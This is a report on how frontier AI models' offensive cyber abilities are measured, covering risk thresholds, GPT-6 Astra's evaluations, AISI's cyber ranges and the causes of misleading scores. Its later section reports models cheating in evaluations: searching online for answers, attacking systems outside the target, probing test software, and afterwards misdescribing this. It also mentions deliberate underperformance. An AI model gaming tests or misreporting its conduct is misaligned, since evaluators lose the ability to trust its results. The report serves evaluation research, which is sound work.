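A yes-or-no threshold treats a model just below it as safe and one just above it as dangerous, even if the difference between them is smaller than the error in the tests. Jackson and colleagues propose estimating the probability of harm with Bayesian networks instead.

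A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which facts influence others. One fact might be whether a model can write expert-level attack code, another whether defenders repair flaws quickly, and another whether a severe attack happens within a year. Each fact has a probability that depends on the facts with arrows pointing to it. When new evidence arrives, such as a test result, a program updates the probabilities throughout the network. The basic rule for updating is

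*P*(capable | pass) = *P*(pass | capable) × *P*(capable) / *P*(pass),

where *P*(capable | pass) means the probability that the model is capable given that it passed.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model can break into well-protected systems. They give it an old test that a capable model would pass 90% of the time. A less capable model would pass 60% of the time, because it may have memorised the answers. A pass raises the probability only from 20% to 27%. If they instead use a new test that a capable model would pass 80% of the time and a less capable one only 10%, a pass raises the probability from 20% to 67%. The new test is more informative even though a capable model is slightly less likely to pass it.

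A full network would also include attackers, defenders and the resulting damage. Evaluators could change one input at a time to see which matters most. They might find, for instance, that faster repairs would reduce the risk more than tighter limits on access. They could also use the capability test results as inputs and set a risk threshold on the network's final probability of severe harm.

Data on attacks that use AI is scarce, so Jackson and colleagues suggest getting the network's numbers by combining that data with expert estimates, weighted by how confident the experts are. But experts often disagree, and reports from security companies may exaggerate threats that their products address. Someone also has to keep revising the network as attackers change. The paper illustrates the approach with phishing and does not propose a definite threshold. At this stage, the final percentage may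 be no better than the evaluators' guesses, and the main benefit of a network is probably that two evaluators who disagree about a model can see which assumption divides them.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time in 2026. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

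A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits for them without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had done so well in early tests that the company could not rule out that it had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI tightened security around the model and paused any internal work with it that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced that it believed Astra did meet the threshold. It released the model two days later, with stronger safeguards.

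OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that contamination, meaning exposure to test material during training, had inflated the score. The benchmark consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the repair, and it has five attempts to build an exploit. It gets full credit if any attempt lets it run code of its choice. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

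To check whether Astra was relying on memorisation, the company built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the period covered by Astra's training data. Astra succeeded much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and needed far less text. It also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks. The new benchmark makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for Astra's ability, but it covers only one piece of software, and its tasks start from flaws that somebody else has found.

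Other tests examined whether Astra could find flaws itself. OpenAI gave it 22 challenges based on real software of the kind companies use to run code safely, read files and control network traffic. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra succeeded in 10 challenges and Sol in 1. Astra's successes included 4 of the 5 challenges on software for running code and 5 of the 14 on software for reading files. OpenAI says it does not rely on these programs alone for its own security, so breaking one would not be enough to break into its systems.

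The evidence closest to the first condition came from long tests on a widely used browser and an operating system. Astra received their source code, standard research tools and a goal, and could use the web and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

Astra broke out of the browser and ran its own code on the computer after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to find several unknown flaws and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

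People had to notice the problem with the browser and set a new target, but OpenAI says they did not help with the attack. The system card gives no success rate for these tests, so they show that Astra can do this but not how often it would succeed. An attacker might also lack the target's source code, but another test suggests that this would be less of an obstacle than it used to be. Astra fully solved 99.2% of 262 tasks that involved working out how a program functions without its source code, compared with 68.7% for Sol, with four attempts allowed per task.

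### Irregular's outside test

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes an outside test that OpenAI arranged. Irregular's main benchmark, FrontierCyber, uses current commercial software and devices with no planted flaws, so a model may have to discover a new flaw to succeed.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
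| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. It found zero-days in widely used software, including a flaw in a database system that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Irregular concluded that attackers could use Astra to put real systems at meaningful risk, but reported that Astra had no success against fully hardened targets.

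Some of the successes were less serious than they might sound. Astra ran code inside a common browser, but Irregular had turned off the sandbox, a barrier that stops such code from reaching the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it. On a phone, Astra found a flaw that let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them, but this would not give an attacker control of the phone.

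The difficulty levels are also imperfect predictions of what these models find difficult. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's success rate was about the same at the lowest three levels. The failures at the top level are weak evidence by themselves because there were only seven challenges. A model with a one-in-five chance of solving each would still fail all seven about 21% of the time (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21).

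Irregular also tested longer attacks using CyScenarioBench, a set of ten simulated operations with several stages. Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for Sol, and completed nine of the operations at least once. The ability to find and exploit flaws had improved greatly, but on tests of avoiding detection, a skill that Rodriguez and colleagues thought evaluators had neglected, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.

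### Do the two conclusions conflict?

OpenAI concluded that Astra could break into many hardened systems, while Irregular found no success against fully hardened ones. Both findings can be true, because "fully hardened" may be a stricter standard than "hardened". Irregular does not define the term in its public account. For example, the official version of a browser has strong protections, but a customer can add others, such as software that monitors for unusual behaviour.

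The test conditions also differed. OpenAI gave Astra web access, many helper agents and more than 40 hours for the browser attack. Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet and does not say how much computing it allowed for each challenge. A model that needs days to break into a target may fail when it has less time. OpenAI's experts also concentrated on a few targets, while Irregular tried a broad collection. One success shows that an attack is possible, but a wide sample gives a better idea of how often such attacks would succeed.

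The disagreement over the threshold's wording is harder to resolve. The first condition requires success in "many" hardened and critical systems. One browser and one operating system are important, but they are not obviously many. Astra's other zero-days add breadth, though Irregular's were not in fully hardened targets, and OpenAI's 22 challenges used software that would normally have further layers of protection around it. The published evidence falls short if "many" is read strictly, but Astra meets the condition if a few of the best-protected products can stand for the rest.

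The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Astra completed most of Irregular's simulated operations, but a complete attack on a hardened target would usually also have to avoid detection, and Astra failed about half of the tests of its ability to do that. Astra only had to meet one condition, however, and OpenAI's explanation of its decision emphasises finding and exploiting unknown flaws, which corresponds to the first.

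OpenAI had good reasons to choose the looser reading. Tests can miss abilities that a determined attacker would bring out, and OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound. The two possible mistakes also have very different costs. Let *p* be the probability that a model really is Critical, *H* the harm that extra safeguards would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of those safeguards. The safeguards are worth having if

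*p* × *H* > *C*.

If *H* is 20 times as large as *C*, a probability of just over 5% is enough to justify acting. This is why it made sense for OpenAI to act in August, when it said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. Acting still has drawbacks, including delays for the company and restrictions on defenders who would have used the model to repair their systems.

Another company could have reached a different verdict from the same results. Without safeguards, Astra would probably cross Amazon's threshold, since it could greatly help a moderately skilled person find and exploit new flaws. One of Meta's thresholds requires "reliable exploitation" of critical zero-days in well-protected, popular software, and Irregular's results make it doubtful that Astra was reliable enough. A statement that a model has or has not crossed a threshold therefore means little unless people know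 which threshold the company used.

### Who decides?

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. According to the Preparedness Framework, senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Irregular provided evidence about Astra, but the decision was OpenAI's.

A company can also change its threshold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework while still deciding how to classify Astra. Revising the rules is reasonable when tests and models change so quickly, but it also lets a company move a limit it is about to cross. OpenAI did not do so in this case, as the conditions it applied in September were essentially the same as those the Frontier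 Model Forum had recorded in January.

Laws now make some of this process public. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Jackson and colleagues note that the California law requires developers of the most advanced models to specify thresholds for catastrophic risk. Publishing these rules lets outsiders check whether a company has followed them and makes it harder for the company to weaken them unnoticed, but it does not ensure that the rules are strict enough.

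The legal and voluntary rules can also cover different models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, depends on the compute thresholds in the law, while its Preparedness Framework does not and may define catastrophic risk differently. A small model with dangerous hacking skills could therefore fall outside the legal framework but still be subject to the company's own rules, which the company is freer to change.

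Better tests would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues argue that society should decide this, because the people who would suffer from a cyberattack mostly have no say in whether a model is released. A hospital patient in Ireland, for example, had no part in choosing the threshold for Astra. The patient might accept some extra risk if the model also helped the hospital repair its systems, but OpenAI currently makes that choice.

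## What have models achieved in offensive tests?

OpenAI's and Irregular's tests compared GPT-6 Astra with a model released only about two months earlier. To measure how quickly such abilities have grown, evaluators have to test many models in the same way over several years. AISI has tracked AI's cyber abilities since 2023, making its tests harder as the models improved. It began by questioning chatbots, then used capture-the-flag tasks, and later built simulated networks.

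### Small tasks

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the institute's "narrow suite", a collection of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The tasks test separate skills, such as attacking a website or working out how a program functions without its source code, and they cover only some of what a real attack requires.

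AISI also grades capture-the-flag tasks by the skill they require, from technical non-expert through apprentice and practitioner to expert. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the average success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% by 2025. No model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

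These percentages show that models have improved, but scores at different levels are hard to compare. AISI therefore also places its narrow tasks on a single scale, the time a human expert would need to complete them.

### How to compute a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated success rate. The calculation has four steps:

1. AISI gives each task a length. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest.
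2. The model attempts the tasks, using at most 2.5 million tokens on each, and AISI records how often it succeeds.
3. Analysts fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.
4. They read off the length at which the curve passes through the chosen success rate, which in AISI's main results is 80%.

For the third step, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, a separate analysis of hacking tasks, uses a logistic curve. Such a curve falls smoothly from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly 0% on very long ones. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert *t* minutes, the curve is

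ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂ *t*,

where *a* and *b* are the numbers that best fit the model's results. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% time horizon *h* satisfies

log₂ *h* = (*a* − ln 4) / *b*.

AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, as long as those tasks resemble the ones in the test suite.

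A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling the length of a task halves the model's odds of success. A model with odds of 4 to 1 on 16-minute tasks would then have odds of 2 to 1 on 32-minute tasks and even odds on 64-minute tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 16 minutes and its 50% horizon 64 minutes.

The 16 minutes measure task difficulty, not how long the model works, and are an average over very different tasks. Models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard, so a horizon is a rough guide to whether a model will succeed at a particular task.

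### How fast the horizon has grown

AISI estimates the pace of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each point in time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The revision raised the implied yearly growth in the horizon from a factor of about 2.8 to about 5.9.

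The February estimate rests on few models, but the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any one of them. Other sets of tasks give similar figures. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons on software tasks, and *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* found about five months using five sets of tasks that range from under a minute to many hours. These estimates share a method, so they could share its errors, such as poor guesses at how long people take. They still make it unlikely that the rapid growth is peculiar to AISI's own tasks.

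Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend. At a doubling every 4.7 months, going from Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes to one of eight hours would take about 23 months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about half a year after it released Sonnet 4.5, and in AISI's tests the new model solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The comparison is crude because Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the best models of its time, but that could explain only a small part of the gap. GPT-5.5 did almost as well as Mythos Preview. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

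### Why the suite reached its limit

AISI also couldn't say how far above the trend the two models were. To fit the curve, analysts need to see where a model starts to fail, and these models rarely failed. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours. If a model solves every task up to that length, a curve that drops at 15 hours may fit its results about as well as one that drops at 150 hours.

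AISI measures this uncertainty by recalculating the horizon on 1,000 random samples of its tasks and runs. For Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the upper end of the resulting range is very high. The six longest tasks also have the fewest human timings, so even the lower end depends on a few judgements about difficulty.

With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks. Without the cap, it succeeded on every attempt at all six, and success rates across the suite were so high that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon. The cap and AISI's simple scaffold keep scores low enough to compare models, but they also understate what each model can do. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon of 16 minutes therefore reflects its performance under tight limits, and an attacker could use many more tokens.

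### Two simulated networks

Even a 12-hour puzzle has a single target, but in a cyber range a model has to carry out a plan across many machines and recover when a step fails. AISI's first two ranges for testing this were The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate attack that Mythos Preview completed in April, and Cooling Tower, a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, which is a computer system that runs physical equipment.

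*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that none of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 completed either range. On The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, with 10 million tokens each. The models completed more steps with larger token budgets. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third step.

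The number of steps completed can overstate a model's progress, because some steps take much longer than others. The best run on The Last Ones completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. But those 22 would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours that the paper estimates for the whole range, or 43%. The 14-hour estimate is also uncertain, since AISI's later report on Mythos Preview gives 20 hours.

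Progress was much faster after February.

| Model | Token limit | Average steps on The Last Ones (of 32) | Attempts that completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |

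On average, the first version of Mythos Preview completed as many steps as the best single run by any of the seven earlier models. It did not complete the Cooling Tower range, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

AISI then received a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. This version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three completions of The Last Ones to six could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur about 37% of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concludes that a model's abilities can change noticeably without a new release, so a test result applies to the version tested, which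 may not be the one customers get.

### Zero Energy

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower ranges had no serious defences, and a model could already finish both. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both models had solved it.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network keeps office, management and research systems apart. It has a separate workstation for the most powerful accounts, signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and runs software that automatically detects and blocks attacks on individual machines.

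The more important change was that AISI planted no route through the network. The builders of The Last Ones had put in a chain of weaknesses for the model to find, so they knew a solution existed and what it was. In Zero Energy, a model had to find a route the builders had not intended. Its objective was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and it received no guidance on how to do so.

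AISI tested three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, is the successor to the GPT-6 Astra described in the previous section.

| Model | Completed runs in which it solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 74% to 100%, so the model would usually succeed under these conditions even at the bottom of that range.

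GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Many reports led with this run, the best of twelve. The median run took almost three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some coverage also wrongly compared the model's five hours with the five months people had spent building the network. AISI has not published a time for human attackers.

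How the models succeeded may matter as much as their speed. When Sonnet 4.5 broke into the copy of the Equifax network without a specialised scaffold, it relied on remembering a famous flaw. In Zero Energy, both Astra models formed hypotheses about how the defended systems worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired the tools they needed. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Installing updates can protect a network against famous flaws, but it helps less against an attacker that investigates the network and works out a new method.

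AISI had expected the range to challenge models for longer. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the tests on the first run. In about seven months, the best result had risen from success in 3 of 10 attempts on a weakly defended network to success in every attempt on a hardened one. AISI is confident that Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference, so it cannot give a rate of progress on these ranges comparable to a doubling time.

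### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result does not show what the public could get the released versions to do.

A configuration mistake also gave the models access to the company's internal systems from the start, when AISI had planned for them to begin outside the company's defences. They had no login details, so they still had to break into those systems, but AISI treats the runs as if an intruder had already gained a foothold. In The Last Ones, AISI gave the models initial access on purpose, so neither that range nor Zero Energy measures how often a model could get into a company from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

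The protective software acted automatically, but no security team was watching, and no person or AI system investigated alarms or cut off machines that behaved strangely. The attack took a median of 15 hours, so an alert team would have had plenty of time to intervene. Astra had also failed about half of Irregular's tests of avoiding detection in September. AISI says that its result does not show whether the models could stay hidden, keep their access or do damage on a live network.

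Zorz lists several smaller departures from reality. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well on the range's virtual machines. The systems had no updates from September 2026 or later. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. Some of these differences made the models' task easier, but the small, simple network could have made it either easier or harder, because a large, untidy company gives an intruder more to search through and also more mistakes to exploit.

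Other conditions, such as the lack of internet access, held the models back. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" and believes that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a skilled person steering the agent could improve them. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. AISI has so far tested only OpenAI's models on the range, so the result doesn't show which company's models are the most capable.

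Constantin reports that AISI believes the results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models are at the Critical level. The results are mainly relevant to the second of OpenAI's two conditions, which concerns new strategies for complete attacks. The evidence published in September was weak on this point. Zero Energy provides considerably stronger evidence, since the models were given only a goal, faced a hardened network and devised their own strategy. It is more debatable whether the attack was complete, because the models began with a foothold and did not have to hide from anyone.

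### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The NCSC responded the same day with a post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which treats the result as a reason for organisations to act. The NCSC cautions that Zero Energy does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of Cyber Essentials, the government's scheme for basic protection. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the post.

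The range was better defended than many real networks, even though it had no security team. Many smaller organisations don't have one either.

The NCSC tells organisations to start with the systems they connect to the internet. They should disconnect anything that does not need to be online and install updates on the rest within hours. They should also take old systems offline if nobody can update or monitor them, and until then assume that an intruder may already be inside. The NCSC also recommends stronger login methods, tested backups, and practice in responding to an attack. It acknowledges that none of this advice is new, but says that any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, so an organisation may need to reconsider weaknesses it once accepted.

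A month earlier, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne saw the danger in old, tolerated weaknesses that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale, rather than in new ways to attack invented by AI. The experiments that the Astra models ran in Zero Energy suggest that the strongest models can also do something less familiar, but an attacker doesn't need to do so against an organisation that still has the old weaknesses.

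The NCSC expects comparable abilities to reach open-weight models during 2027. This forecast relies on AISI reporting that such models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 6 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests. But AISI cautioned that its comparison of open-weight and closed models earlier in 2026 could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the sudden jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The jump to Zero Energy came later still. The forecast is a sensible basis for planning, but it could be wrong by many months.

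### What happens when someone defends the network

The NCSC also thinks defenders could probably detect attacks like those in Zero Energy, but detection helps only if they respond in time. For this reason, Sperisen and colleagues argue that offensive tests should include active defenders. Few published tests include them yet.

AISI let agents running on several frontier models look for weaknesses in its staging environment, a copy of its live systems with the same defences. Every model found something worth fixing. AISI reports that one basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. This is a small piece of evidence against relying on a basic product alone. It does not show that agents are undetectable, because AISI also had more advanced monitoring.

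*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker on several simulated networks, first without defenders and then against AI agents that strengthened the machines' security, watched for intruders and responded during the attack. The networks included some from MHBench, the benchmark built for Incalmo, and two undisclosed scenarios from a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces.

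The researchers tried three ways of deploying the defence on MHBench. The first put a single agent on a machine that the attacker would probably have to pass through. The second put a separate agent on every machine, each working alone. The third gave one agent full control of all the machines, so it could apply the same protections everywhere. The table shows the attacker's results against the most effective defence in each scenario.

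| Network | What the attacker captured with no defender | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | All targets | None |
| MHBench, 30 machines | All targets | None |
| Military intelligence scenario | All 16 machines | None |
| Company scenario | 11 of 13 machines | About 6 machines, at a third of the speed |

These large effects show how much a test without defenders can leave out, but they don't show that AI defenders generally beat AI attackers. The attacker had only an hour on each MHBench network and, even unopposed, captured only 41% of the targets across the eight networks tested. Some of the protection may also have come from repairs made in the first few minutes rather than from catching the intruder. In the military scenario, existing security measures helped sustain the defence.

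The choice of model mattered in the company scenario. The attacker took about 6 machines when the defence ran on Claude Opus 4.6. When it ran on alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers, the attacker took 11, as many as with no defence at all. Alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times as fast as Opus 4.6 did and removed malicious software that Opus 4.6 had left alone, but it failed to replace login details and locked itself out of a system it was supposed to protect. On MHBench, however, the smaller model protected the targets as well as the larger one under both strategies the researchers compared.

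Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges of this kind will stay useful for longer than fixed ones, because better models will strengthen both attackers and defenders. They cite an earlier competition in which AI agents attacked and defended at the same time, with no statistically significant difference between attack and defence. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, or for the company that supplied the exercises. Both companies would benefit if AI defenders and more elaborate ranges became widely used.

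Their argument also assumes that defenders can use new models as freely as attackers. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, disputed this in September. Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep up. The lockout illustrates one difficulty. An attacker loses little when an agent makes a mistake on somebody else's computer, but if a company gives an agent full control of its own machines, a mistake could halt its business.

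*BlueSTAR* (2026) describes a defence designed for this problem in networks that connect office computers to industrial equipment. Fixed rules handle familiar threats quickly, and language models handle cases that require combining evidence from different places or times. In tests on two live ranges with seven attack chains, the system contained known threats quickly and also stopped attacks that required more reasoning, including some that used stolen login details, involved several attackers at once or tried to disrupt physical processes. The attack chains imitated real intrusions, but the attackers were not necessarily AI agents, so the results may not apply to an opponent that experiments as the Astra models did. The researchers score a defence on how far the intruder got, how badly the most important systems suffered, and how much disruption the defence itself caused.

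## What can make a test misleading or dangerous?

A test can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. If the score is too low, a company may release a dangerous model without enough protection. If the score is too high, defenders may needlessly lose access to a useful tool. Evaluators can correct many of these errors, but some of the conditions that make a test more accurate also make it more likely to harm people outside the test.

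### Why scores come out too low

Models often fail because testers stop them too early. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found relative gains of up to 59% when a model could use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the point at which extra tokens stop helping. They used AISI's results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times the cap in AISI's time-horizon tests. To see whether a model was still improving when it reached the cap *T*, they calculated

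growth = (*y*(*T*) − *y*(*T*/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

where *y*(*T*) is the percentage of attempts that succeed within *T* tokens. The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model's score rose from 60% to 63% as the budget doubled from 25 to 50 million tokens, its growth would be about 10. The researchers treated anything below 1 as a sign that the model had levelled off.

None of the ten models had levelled off by 50 million tokens, but each made 355 attempts, so two extra successes in the second half of the budget were enough to count as still improving. That budget therefore did not reveal everything these models could do, though a larger one might add only a little for some of them. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two, Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, had levelled off, probably because Sonnet 4.5 was stuck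 and Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

Newer models solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently when they had large budgets. Testing with a small budget can therefore underestimate a new model more than an old one, which makes progress look slower than it is. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores for a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. Low-budget scores show what a person with little money could do, and high-budget scores show what a well-funded group could do.

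Weak elicitation also lowers scores, as the comparison between Incalmo and a plain scaffold showed. Evaluators can try several scaffolds and report the best result. But if they tune a scaffold on the same tasks they use for the final score, that score will be higher than the system would get on other targets, so they need to set some tasks aside for the final test.

A third cause is counting refusals as inability, as Amazon partly did with Nova Premier. A model that refuses 40% of tasks and solves 30% has solved half of the tasks it attempted. Even this corrected figure is rough, because the model may refuse the hardest or most dangerous tasks most often. AISI instead asks developers to switch off their filters, though this does not remove refusals trained into the model. A model could also do badly on purpose, and AISI has tested ten methods of detecting this.

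### Why scores come out too high

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test material, which can raise the model's score. It is most likely with public tasks, since people publish solutions to them. A contaminated score can still be informative, because many organisations have not repaired publicly known flaws, and criminals benefit from a model that has memorised them. But the score is not evidence that the model could find new flaws.

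Evaluators can use unpublished tasks, or tasks based on flaws that became public after the model's training, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt ExploitBench. If a model does much worse on new tasks than on old ones of similar difficulty, memory probably explains part of the old score. But new tasks do not stay new for long. To test a closed model, evaluators also have to send private tasks to the developer's servers and trust the developer not to train on them.

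An agent with internet access can also look up a solution during the test, which UK AISI regards as cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by AISI, defines cheating as an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, and that aims to reach the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. All five models it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The website 0dev reports 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* reports 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier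 Model Cheated* (2026), each model made 475 runs, so these rates correspond to 67, 60 and 37 runs. The difference between the two OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between them and Mythos Preview.

AISI used another language model to look for cheating and treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds, because this monitor may have missed some cases. Some models searched the internet for solutions. Others attacked systems that were not the target, or probed the test software in case it revealed the answer. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which suggests that it depends more on how a developer trains a model than on how capable the model is.

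Asking the models was not a reliable check for cheating. When AISI questioned them afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

People therefore have to read the transcripts, the records of what the models did. AISI does this by hand for all the capability results it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, cheating has not inflated any of them, but reviewers can miss cheating. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, has built an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating.

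Even when reviewers catch every case of cheating, they have to decide how to score it. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and reaches the answer to 10 more by cheating. Its score is 60% if those 10 count as successes and 50% if they count as failures. The model's real ability is probably in between, because it might have solved some of the 10 honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Publishing both scores would show how much the result depends on the scoring decision.

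Tests without defenders produce a different kind of overestimate. The model really does what the test asks, but people may assume it could do the same to a well-protected company. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI also concluded that undefended networks would no longer be enough to distinguish between the most capable models. Evaluators can add defences, as AISI did in Zero Energy, but set-up mistakes can still make a test easier than intended, as an accidental foothold did there.

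### Small samples, human times and saturated tests

Chance can push a score either way. For a success rate *p* measured over *n* attempts, the margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

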